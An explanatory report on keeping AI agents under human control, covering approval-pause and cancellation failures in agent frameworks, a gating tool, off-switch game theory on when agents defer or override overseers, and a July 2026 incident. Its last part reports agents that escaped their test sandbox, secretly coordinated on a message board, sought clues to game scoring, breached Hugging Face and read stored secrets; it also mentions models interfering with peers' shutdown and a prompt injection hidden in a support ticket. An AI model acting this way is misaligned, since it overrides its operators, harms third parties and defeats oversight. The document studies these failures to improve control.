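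Khan found this failure in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action. Answering faster would not help, because the second payment finishes before the framework can receive any answer. To find the limits of the problem, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 parallel actions in the same step as the pause ran during it. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions placed behind the approval. The pause therefore holds back actions placed directly behind it and prevents new steps from starting, but it does not stop actions that start alongside it.

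Resuming a paused agent can cause a double payment. LangGraph restarts a paused step from its first line. If that step charges a €40 delivery fee and then asks the owner to approve the main payment, the agent charges the fee again when the owner approves. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's keep a record of completed work and did not repeat it. LangGraph's documentation warns developers about the restart, but the person who clicks "approve" may never have seen the warning.

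The model also needs a correct account of what happened before the pause. Joshi recommends separate messages for an action that did not run, one that did not finish and one that nobody refused. In Joshi's own harness, when a stop closed an approval request, the model received the message "denied, do not retry". An agent might then never make a payment that the owner had no objection to.

Cancellation can also fail to stop a payment that has already started. In all five Python frameworks, if the owner cancelled just after the payment tool had started on a separate *thread* (work that runs alongside the main program), the framework confirmed the cancellation but the payment went through a second later. In the three where Khan also tried a tool written as interruptible code, cancellation worked. LangGraph.js failed even with a tool written this way, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt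 that kind of work once it has begun. Whether cancellation works can therefore depend on how the tool is coded, which the owner never sees.

A time limit can be similarly misleading. If a framework reports after 30 seconds that a payment has timed out, but the payment completes two seconds later, an owner who believed the report may pay again. The frameworks differed most on this test. OpenAI's does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, which at least warns the developer in advance. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the action had completed.

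The best time to stop an agent depends on the action in progress. A mass deletion is better interrupted, but a half-made payment is probably better finished, so that the café's records agree with the bank's. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes a framework, outside Khan's six, that lets developers cancel an agent immediately, after the current model call, or after the current tool calls have finished. If the agent takes too long to reach the chosen point, the framework cancels it immediately.

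Developers could also move their agents to Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes that keeps a journal of completed steps. In Khan's tests, it prevented duplicate actions even after a forced restart. It did not hold back parallel actions while one action waited for approval, although nothing in its documentation suggests that it would. A cancellation reached a running task only if the task regularly checked in with the engine.

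### How often models trigger the failure

An action can run during an approval pause only if the model requests it together with something else in a single turn. Khan measured how often this happens with live models, using LangGraph and three tasks likely to provoke it. Four models attempted each task 100 times. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the consequential action ran during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. DeepSeek's model never made such a combined request.

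The figure of 215 depends heavily on the set-up. On a wider set of ten tasks, GPT-4o requested the risky combination in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool, and Claude in 4%. Khan's test program put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another, so an escape was almost certain once the model had requested both, and one occurred all 215 times. The random workflows suggest that an approval step directly before the action would have delayed the action until it was approved. The live test therefore measures how often these models make a risky plan, but not how often developers build a program that would allow it.

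The problem hardly appeared on more ordinary work. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. In 71 of them the model requested an action that would need approval, and it never combined one with a harmless lookup. Claude made its changes one at a time, but GPT-4o requested two or more together in 9 of the 52 turns in which it requested any. This is more dangerous than combining a change with a lookup, because approving one change does not stop the other from going ahead.

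Khan calls the gap latent, meaning it is present in the software but models seldom expose it. How often they do so depends heavily on the type of task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying new software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Attackers can also provoke simultaneous requests. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket, and in 121 of 400 runs the model requested the refund alongside other actions. All 121 refunds went out during the pause.

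There is less evidence from real use. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, six about repeated actions and two about cancellation. The other five concern several approval requests open at once, but none describes an action that went ahead while someone was still deciding. Users may not have noticed this failure, or it may be rare. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine actions more or less often. Because the frameworks do not enforce an order, switching to a new model could change the risk even if the rest of the program stays the same.

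### One gate for every outside action

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program between the agent's tools and the outside world. Before a tool acts, it sends the gate the name of the run, a label for the action and a note of whether the action needs approval. The gate then works through a fixed list:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released an action with this label in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
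3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after the gate releases the action. If the owner cancels the run while a payment is still being prepared, the gate will refuse the payment when it arrives, regardless of what the framework has stopped. The gate holds individual actions and does not freeze the run, so the dairy's payment would wait for the owner only if the developer had marked it as needing approval. While a decision is pending, other branches can continue to read data and make plans, perhaps using information that the decision will make out of date.

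With the gate in place, no action went through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. The gate also prevented every other failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks. To check that it did not obstruct legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench shop conversations in which every change had to pass through the gate and was approved immediately. All 20 requested changes went through. The gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Twenty conversations are a small sample, but a person takes seconds or minutes to approve a payment, so the gate's delay is unlikely to matter.

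The guarantee holds only if every outside action passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool can bypass it. On Linux, the operating system can block all network connections except those to the gate, so a forgotten tool produces a visible error instead of an unnoticed payment. Tools that act through shared files or memory need separate restrictions. The gate also checks a cryptographic code on each decision, but it can't detect a stolen key or an employee who approves under pressure. If the gate fails, every action that depends on it stops, which Khan considers the right outcome when actions are irreversible.

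Every attempt at the same payment should have the same label, such as "Pay roaster, order 1182". If a retry creates a new label, the gate treats the retry as a new payment and releases it. If two different payments share a label, the gate blocks the second, which is inconvenient but easier to notice.

SoundGate cannot recall an action that it has released. For some payments, the bank first reserves the money and later transfers it. If the owner approves the reservation but rejects the transfer, the reservation remains until somebody removes it. Because the gate blocks duplicates, it will also refuse a retry if the café's program crashes after the gate releases a payment but before the tool sends it. A person will then have to find out whether the roaster was paid.

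An approval gate would probably have helped Yue, because compaction can't erase a rule that is stored outside the conversation. But OpenClaw was using typed commands, and a single command could trash every email older than a given date, so approval would have protected her only if the request had shown how much the command would delete.

### Freezing agents that exchange messages

SoundGate controls what leaves the collective. A freeze also has to preserve the agents' ongoing interactions, including messages sent but not yet received.

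Suppose the café has a purchasing agent with a budget of €500 and a delivery agent with €200. The purchasing agent sends the delivery agent €100 of its budget, and the message takes a second to arrive. The total is €700 throughout. If the software saves the two agents' states at different moments, the saved total can be wrong.

| What the software saves | Purchasing agent | Delivery agent | In flight | Total |
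|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent before sending, delivery agent after receiving | €500 | €300 | None | €800 |
| Purchasing agent after sending, delivery agent before receiving | €400 | €200 | Not saved | €600 |
| A consistent snapshot | €400 | €200 | €100 | €700 |

Restarting from the €800 version creates money, since the purchasing agent may send the same €100 again, while restarting from the €600 version loses the transfer. Saving both states at an agreed time would not solve the problem, because computers do not share a perfectly accurate clock, and even if they did, the message could still be in transit at that moment.

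In 1985 the computer scientists K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a solution that needs no shared clock. Agents send each other a special message called a marker, which separates what came before the snapshot from what came after. In the café's case, with the €100 already on its way, it could work as follows:

1. The delivery agent saves its state, €200, and sends a marker to the purchasing agent. From then on, it records whatever arrives from that agent.
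2. The purchasing agent receives the marker, saves its state, €400, and sends a marker back.
3. The €100 reaches the delivery agent, which records it as in flight. It arrives ahead of the marker because messages between the two agents arrive in the order they were sent.
4. The marker arrives, and the delivery agent stops recording.

The snapshot now contains €400, €200 and an undelivered €100. A snapshot is *consistent* if every message it records as received is also recorded as sent. The €800 came from a snapshot that did not meet this condition. Recording the messages in flight prevents the loss that led to the €600.

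Chandy and Lamport's algorithm lets the agents keep working while they take the snapshot. In a freeze based on it, each agent would stop working once it had saved its state, but keep storing incoming messages until the markers arrived. On restart, the software would deliver the stored €100 exactly once. AgentCity's software can freeze a single agent, but this doesn't determine what happens to the messages its partners have already sent.

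The algorithm needs one marker in each direction between every pair of agents that communicate. If 200 agents all message one another, it needs 200 × 199 = 39,800 markers. Computers can send that many small messages quickly, but the snapshot is complete only when the slowest agent has responded. The algorithm also assumes that no agent fails and that every message arrives intact, once and in order. An agent that belongs to another company may not handle markers, and one waiting for a long model reply may not respond for minutes.

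The snapshot does not cover banks and other outside services either. If the saved state dates from just before a payment, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. SoundGate would block the duplicate unless operators had also restored its log to the earlier date. Even with the log intact, a language model may plan differently the second time, for example by splitting a €100 payment into two of €50. The labels would then probably be new, and the gate would release both payments. Before unfreezing the agents, someone should therefore compare their saved state with the bank's records.

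## The off-switch game with one agent and with several

A gate like SoundGate works whatever an agent's goal is, as long as the agent can't get around it. A capable agent might find a way around it, so it matters whether the agent has a reason to look. An agent with a fixed goal usually has one, even without a survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once someone has switched it off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this as a game between one person and one agent. The agent wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which may be negative, and it has three options:

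- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, for a result of U, or switches the agent off, for a result of 0.

### Why an uncertain agent would wait

Suppose the person knows U and always chooses correctly. The action then goes ahead only if it does some good, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger:

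value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

E is the average over everything the agent thinks possible, weighted by probability. Acting at once is worth E[U], switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better than both if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The café's agent might be considering a bulk order of milk. It estimates an 80% chance that the order is worth +10 to the owner and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, because the owner may be about to close for repairs.

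| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the owner | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |

Waiting beats acting by 4, which is the expected loss that the owner's veto prevents (a 20% chance of losing 20). If the agent were sure the order was worth +10, waiting would have no advantage because there would be no loss to prevent.

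The agent must also treat the owner's decision as information about U. If it thinks the owner approves 90% of requests regardless of merit, waiting is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which is less than the 4 it expects from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an off switch that is used regardless of merit to a lightning strike.

Designers can't solve the problem by making agents as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, an agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

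### What delay does to the result

In the original game, waiting does not reduce the payoff. If it reduces the payoff by c, waiting is worth 8 − c in the milk example, and acting becomes the better choice once c exceeds 4. If the payoff falls by 0.5 a minute, the owner has eight minutes to answer before that happens.

When many agents ask the same person, some may wait longer than eight minutes. Suppose 200 agents each send a request like this one at the same moment, and the owner spends 30 seconds on each. The owner answers 16 of them within eight minutes and the last after 100 minutes. By their own estimates, the 184 agents that waited longer than eight minutes would have done better to act without asking.

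Sometimes the owner would agree with them, because an empty shelf has a real cost. But the agent decides using its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If it puts the chance of the bad outcome at 5% when the true chance is 20%, it expects to gain only 0.05 × 20 = 1 from waiting. Since waiting costs 2, it will act, even though waiting would be worth 6 to the owner and acting only 4.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a penalty for communicating to a version of the game in which the agent learns what a person wants from examples of the person's choices. With that penalty, an agent that has no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who is always right, because it would be penalised for requesting an answer it already expects. They also ran 1,000 simulations without the penalty, giving the agent 30 error-prone comparisons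 to learn from. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues sensibly advise people who value the off switch not to penalise an agent for asking, though this doesn't reduce the number of questions waiting for a person to answer.

### What human error does to the result

People also give wrong answers. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability r, whether the order is good or bad:

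value of waiting = 8 × (1 − r) − 4 × r = 8 − 12r

Waiting is worth less than acting if the owner is wrong more than a third of the time. If the delay also lowers the payoff by 2, that threshold falls to a sixth. An owner who hurries through the queue may therefore gain nothing, because quicker answers reduce the loss from delay but are probably wrong more often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

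chance of approval = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U ÷ β))

A higher β means a more error-prone person. At a β of 10, the owner would wrongly block the good milk order about 27% of the time and approve the bad one about 12% of the time. Waiting would be worth about 5.4, which is still more than acting. Their example of a person who should not have the switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

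Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly where the limit lies when the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent waits if

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

With σ and β both at 1, the agent waits as long as the mean is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts if the mean is above that range and switches itself off if the mean is below it. Doubling σ widens the range to between −2 and 2. This example uses a bell curve for convenience, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers beliefs and human errors with any distribution, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

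In these formulas, β is the agent's estimate of the person's judgement, which could be mistaken or out of date. An agent that underrates a competent adjudicator will override that person in the belief that it is helping them. This may be the model's most worrying feature in practice, since agents that outperform people at many tasks would have some reason to doubt human judgement.

Some objections don't depend on human error. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an agent might not value learning, and that one that does might still not learn what people prefer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the agent each see only part of the situation, so waiting can be the worse choice even if the person reasons perfectly. For example, the café's agent might know that the dairy is about to run out, while the owner sees only an unusually large bill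 and refuses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent with another source of information about U might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide alone.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a small set of objectives, including a working off switch, above the agent's task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for losing the switch. This approach doesn't rely on the agent's doubts. The switch counts as working only if the agent ends up off when it waits and the person says "off". The proof applies to an agent that has these objectives, and builders would still have to train a model to have them.

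### Two agents that would each wait alone

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) modeled several agents and found that suitable beliefs could make them corrigible in some special cases. Agrawal and colleagues later studied a more general game and found that agents that are each corrigible alone may not be corrigible together.

In their model, one person oversees all the agents, and each agent chooses to act, wait or switch off without knowing what the others will choose. The agents all receive the same payoff, but they may disagree about what an action is worth. With two agents, the payoff is u₁ if only agent 1's action goes ahead, u₂ if only agent 2's does, and some function f(u₁, u₂) if both do.

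An agent is *individually corrigible* if, when every other agent is off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. The definition for a group uses the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no agent could gain by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options. The definition excludes equilibria in which agents choose at random.

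Their main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent, and a marketing manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, so the joint payoff is

f(u₁, u₂) = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂

Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager's β is 1. Alone, each agent is just inside the limit of 0.5 and prefers waiting, which it values at 0.49, to acting, which it values at 0.48. Together, they face the following choices. Each cell gives agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's.

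| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. That cuts agent 2's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.03, which agent 2 can raise to 0.10 by acting too. When both act, neither can gain by changing only its own choice, and this is true of no other cell in the table. Both agents then expect less than if both had waited, and the manager no longer has a say in either campaign.

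An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Acting prevents that. The agent gains from acting only because the manager can make mistakes. If the manager always picked the best option available, waiting would be at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other agent did.

### When a group stays corrigible

Agrawal and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if payoffs add up, so that f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂. Agent 2's contribution is then the same whether agent 1 acts, waits or switches off, so it cancels out when agent 1's options are compared. If every agent strictly prefers to wait when alone, everyone waiting is the only equilibrium, however many agents there are. The payoffs from a coffee order and a window cleaner booking might add up in this way, but those from two orders that share a van or a budget do not.

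Without additivity, there is no such guarantee. Suppose two agents' actions are worth an extra 0.15 when both go ahead, perhaps because the orders share a delivery charge. An agent that expects 0.40 from acting alone is within the limit of 0.5. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action is worth 0.55, so it acts too.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because any departure from it can break the guarantee, though not every group fails. With the same bonus, an agent that expected only 0.10 from its action would still wait. To test a group, they take the difference an agent's action makes when the other agent acts, and apply the single-agent formula to that difference. In the advertising example, both agents acting becomes an equilibrium once each expects more than 0.30 from its own campaign and correspondingly less than −0.30 from the other's. So agents can fail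 together while each is well within the single-agent limit. The researchers' plots also include cases where both acting and both waiting are equilibria, and the outcome then depends on what each agent expects the other to do.

They suggest several remedies without testing them. Designers could keep payoffs close to additive, for example by giving each campaign its own budget. They could also make each agent's reward reflect its effect on the others, or reward waiting directly. In the advertising example, a bonus of 0.1 for waiting would make it the best choice whatever the other agent did. But the designer would need to know the payoffs to set the bonus, and a large bonus would lead agents to send even more requests to a busy manager. Agents could also tell each other that they intend to wait, if something stopped them from misreporting it.

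A gate that blocks every unapproved action would remove the top row and left-hand column of the table, so both agents would wait. The numbers still matter because they show how much an agent expects to gain by getting around the gate.

These theoretical results assume agents that calculate expected payoffs, know one another's beliefs and don't change their own. Real agents may instead copy one another. According to Anderson, some of the OpenAI agents did so in July 2026, when they cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue an attack. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found in 2026 tests that AI models sometimes interfered with another model's shutdown. The game also has only one overseer, and Agrawal and colleagues expect groups with several overseers to be harder to keep corrigible.

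### Learning from other agents' interruptions

The off-switch game concerns a single decision, whereas in *reinforcement learning* an agent tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. Because interruptions affect its rewards, such an agent might also learn to avoid them, without reasoning about an off switch. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called a single learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted.

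El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed why that isn't enough for a group. In their example, two self-driving cars travel along a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars and reduces their reward. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close behind, for fear of a crash. Bob's car is never interrupted itself, but it learns from the interruptions of Adam's car to follow too closely, even though this carries a small penalty. Adam's brake still works, but he no longer dares to use it, even on snow.

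*Dynamic safe interruptibility* sets two conditions for a group:

1. Agents can come to obey interruptions almost every time and still try every action in every situation without limit.
2. Given the agents' current estimates, the situation and the action taken, the way each agent updates its estimates does not depend on how likely interruptions are.

El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the property holds for *joint action learners*, which see what every agent did and estimate the value of each combination of actions. These learners must explore enough and use a learning rule that doesn't directly depend on the probability of interruption. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of expected rewards, qualifies. But the table grows very fast with the number of agents. If each agent has ten actions, five agents have 100,000 combinations in every situation, and 200 agents have 10^200.

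Most large groups would therefore have to use *independent learners*, which track only their own actions, but the property fails for these learners. In the proof, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. An interruption forces agent A to choose 0 and agent B to choose 1. Suppose B currently prefers 1 and explores at random 20% of the time. Without interruptions, B chooses 0 in 10% of rounds, so choosing 0 earns A a reward 10% of the time. If interruptions take effect 90% of the time, that rate falls to 1%. A can't detect the cause, so it learns that 0 is a poor choice.

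The remedy is to tell every agent whenever any agent is interrupted, and to have them all exclude that step from learning. With this change, independent learners satisfy both conditions. However, a large group could waste a lot of experience. If each of 200 agents had an independent 1% chance of interruption at each step, the agents could learn from only about 13% of steps. Agents with different owners would also have to report their interruptions to one another honestly.

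Even when the property holds, interruptions can push a group towards one stable pattern of behaviour over another, because they make some situations more common. The proofs also assume that agents store their estimates in a table and see the whole situation. Language models are neural networks, which generalise from one situation to another. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that such a network may learn too much from the situations that interruptions push it into, and they leave that case to later work.

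## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face: how long people took to respond

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody was there to answer the agents, whereas in the off-switch game a person always is. The alert that led OpenAI to stop them came eight days after the break-in began, although some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May.

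Most of the detail comes from two reports dated 26 August. OpenAI's technical report gives the times of events to the minute. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, called ExploitGym, and meant each to work alone. By METR's count, about 1,200 of them sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They communicated through a message board the agents had made inside Artifactory, a store of software packages that all the agents could reach. About 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks with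 no valid solution, and they sought clues on Hugging Face to how OpenAI scored the test.

### What people knew and when

The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report, except that METR dates the lockout on 13 July.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message asking other agents for help | No recorded response |
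| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the messages |
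| 7 July | Started new test runs | OpenAI had approved the restart |
| 8 July | Reached the internet (00:06) and began a new board (16:01) | No recorded response |
| 11 July | Extracted the first internal data from Hugging Face (04:38) | No recorded response at OpenAI |
| 13 July | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
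| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert reached OpenAI (12:03), and responders began stopping the runs (17:37) |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced its role |

Hugging Face recognised the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the attack "earlier this week", after the intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend. The company therefore took about two days to notice them and lock them out. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, which may have slowed its response.

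When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which model had powered it. OpenAI's responders found the connection on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the theft and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The companies had been in contact three days earlier and might have identified the agents sooner if they had compared evidence then.

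Reuters gave a partly different timeline. It reported in July, in an account that Antena 3 republished in Romanian, that an agent tried to escape on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's log supports the attack dates but records the first renewed internet access at 00:06 on 8 July. An agent found a fuller route out on 9 July, so Reuters' sources may have meant that event. The Romanian version also dates both companies' public statements to around 20 July, but Hugging Face published on 16 July and OpenAI (2026) on 21 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman alleged inaccuracies in Reuters' reporting but declined to identify them.

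OpenAI also gives conflicting dates for the rebuilding of Artifactory. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists it under 8 July, but according to the technical report the new system was online at 01:16 on 6 July. METR also gives 6 July.

### Where the days went

OpenAI noticed a problem 8 days and 7 hours after the agents first took data from Hugging Face, and began stopping them 5 hours and 34 minutes later. Noticing took 97% of the total time. OpenAI's log doesn't separate the time spent deciding to stop the agents from the time spent sending the order. The alert had flagged unusual use of internal credentials, and responders had to trace it to a particular test before they knew what to stop.

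If the response is timed from 27 June, the delay came after staff had already noticed the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call that day had traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board. They decided to let the run continue, and 22 days passed before OpenAI stopped it for good. OpenAI gives no reason for their decision. Stopping one test would have been far less disruptive than the shutdowns that followed in July.

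One team had already seen the agents' behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board. The time to notice therefore depends on whether the clock stops when any employee sees the problem or when someone with the authority to act understands it. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company conceded the early signals could have triggered a faster response, amid renewed calls for curbs on the technology.

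The response time of 5 hours and 34 minutes on 19 July also left time for harm. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. But if an alert had arrived with the first theft of data on 11 July, responders acting at the same speed could have begun stopping the agents at 10:12, almost six hours before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

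OpenAI was also lucky that the alert came when it did. The agents set it off by attacking OpenAI's own systems, and that attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the break-in only from Hugging Face's investigators.

Before then, the attack had shrunk for a reason nobody has explained. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. There is no sign that anyone meant to intervene, so the pause is weak evidence of how well people could have controlled the collective.

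Hugging Face could close its own systems and ask Modal, a cloud company, to cut off a customer's server that the agents were using. Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. They kept running after the lockout, and over the next six days some turned to OpenAI's internal network.

### The monitoring that was off

Before the incident, OpenAI had software that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It covered many large training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

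The estimate is plausible, because the new board had been active for 60 hours by then and agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made it after the event, when it had already tuned the monitors used in its review to recognise this kind of behaviour. A day's warning might also have been too late for Modal's customer, whose server the agents entered 44 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A page to the security team would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

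### Clearing the message board

OpenAI had interrupted the collective once without realising it. After the outage on 4 July, responders found an unauthorised account in Artifactory, took the system offline and replaced it with a clean copy, which erased the agents' messages. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists deleting the messages among OpenAI's repairs, which makes the deletion sound deliberate. OpenAI calls it a side effect, which fits better with its admission that the leaders in charge did not know how the agents were using the board, even though the responders of 27 June had identified it.

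The new system had no messages for about 63 hours, but cybersecurity tests were paused for much of that time. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 on 7 July. Some had internet access about three hours later and a working board within 19 hours. That evening, another agent that didn't know about the first board started a second one, which became much more popular. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

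The agents evidently did not need the old messages to rebuild. They still shared a system they could write to, and many still had tasks they couldn't solve honestly. OpenAI also says the research model had trained while the earlier board was in use, so it may have learned the habit then. If an operator wipes a channel and then runs the same model under the same conditions, the agents will probably create a new one.

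Removing a channel while agents keep running is even less reliable. The agents that METR studied had several other ways to communicate, including other parts of Artifactory and outside websites, although the main board carried most of their messages. Deleting a board also removes a good place to watch the agents as a group. OpenAI preserved the old system's storage, so it could have read the messages before restarting the tests. It had the equivalent of a freeze, but it fixed the security flaw it knew about and resumed work without finding out what the agents had been doing together.

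If responders stop agents without clearing what they leave behind, later agents may use it. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found access keys and code that earlier agents had stored in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. This time, responders stopped the runs and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that research environment. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes the whole episode as three successive communities of agents, each arising from what the previous one left behind.

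### What OpenAI halted afterwards

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything using the research model's family, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model itself. Staff then found a little-used version from the same family that the earlier shutdown had missed, and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the first order.

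OpenAI moved the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations. This quarantine is closer to a freeze than to termination because OpenAI could run the model again.

The company also slowed work on other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI attributes these delays partly to the incident and partly to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

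OpenAI made monitoring of written reasoning compulsory for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose what share of its total computing this covers. The overhead would be 2% of the computing OpenAI uses to run models if it monitored a tenth of that computing, and 10% if it monitored half.

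The new response rules may matter more. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would require them to pause it unless they could show that the alert was safe to ignore.

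A pause at 12:33 on 19 July, half an hour after the alert, would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But responders did not yet know which test was responsible, so they would have had to pause a wide range of work. An alert about written reasoning should at least identify the run. The two half-hours together are still a long time for a large collective, whose members would exchange about 580 messages in an hour at the main board's average rate.

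OpenAI is building a tool to halt tests across the company by task or type of agent, and a system to end a test if the staff it pages do not respond. It has also promised to specify who may pause a run and who may approve a restart, but its August reports do not name them. A rule about restarts would address the decision of 7 July, which allowed the attack.

### What the investigators could check

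Outsiders have verified the agents' behaviour much more thoroughly than OpenAI's response to it. METR and Redwood agreed not to assess OpenAI's investigation, safeguards or planned repairs. The reported times of OpenAI's internal alerts and stop orders therefore come mainly from the company itself.

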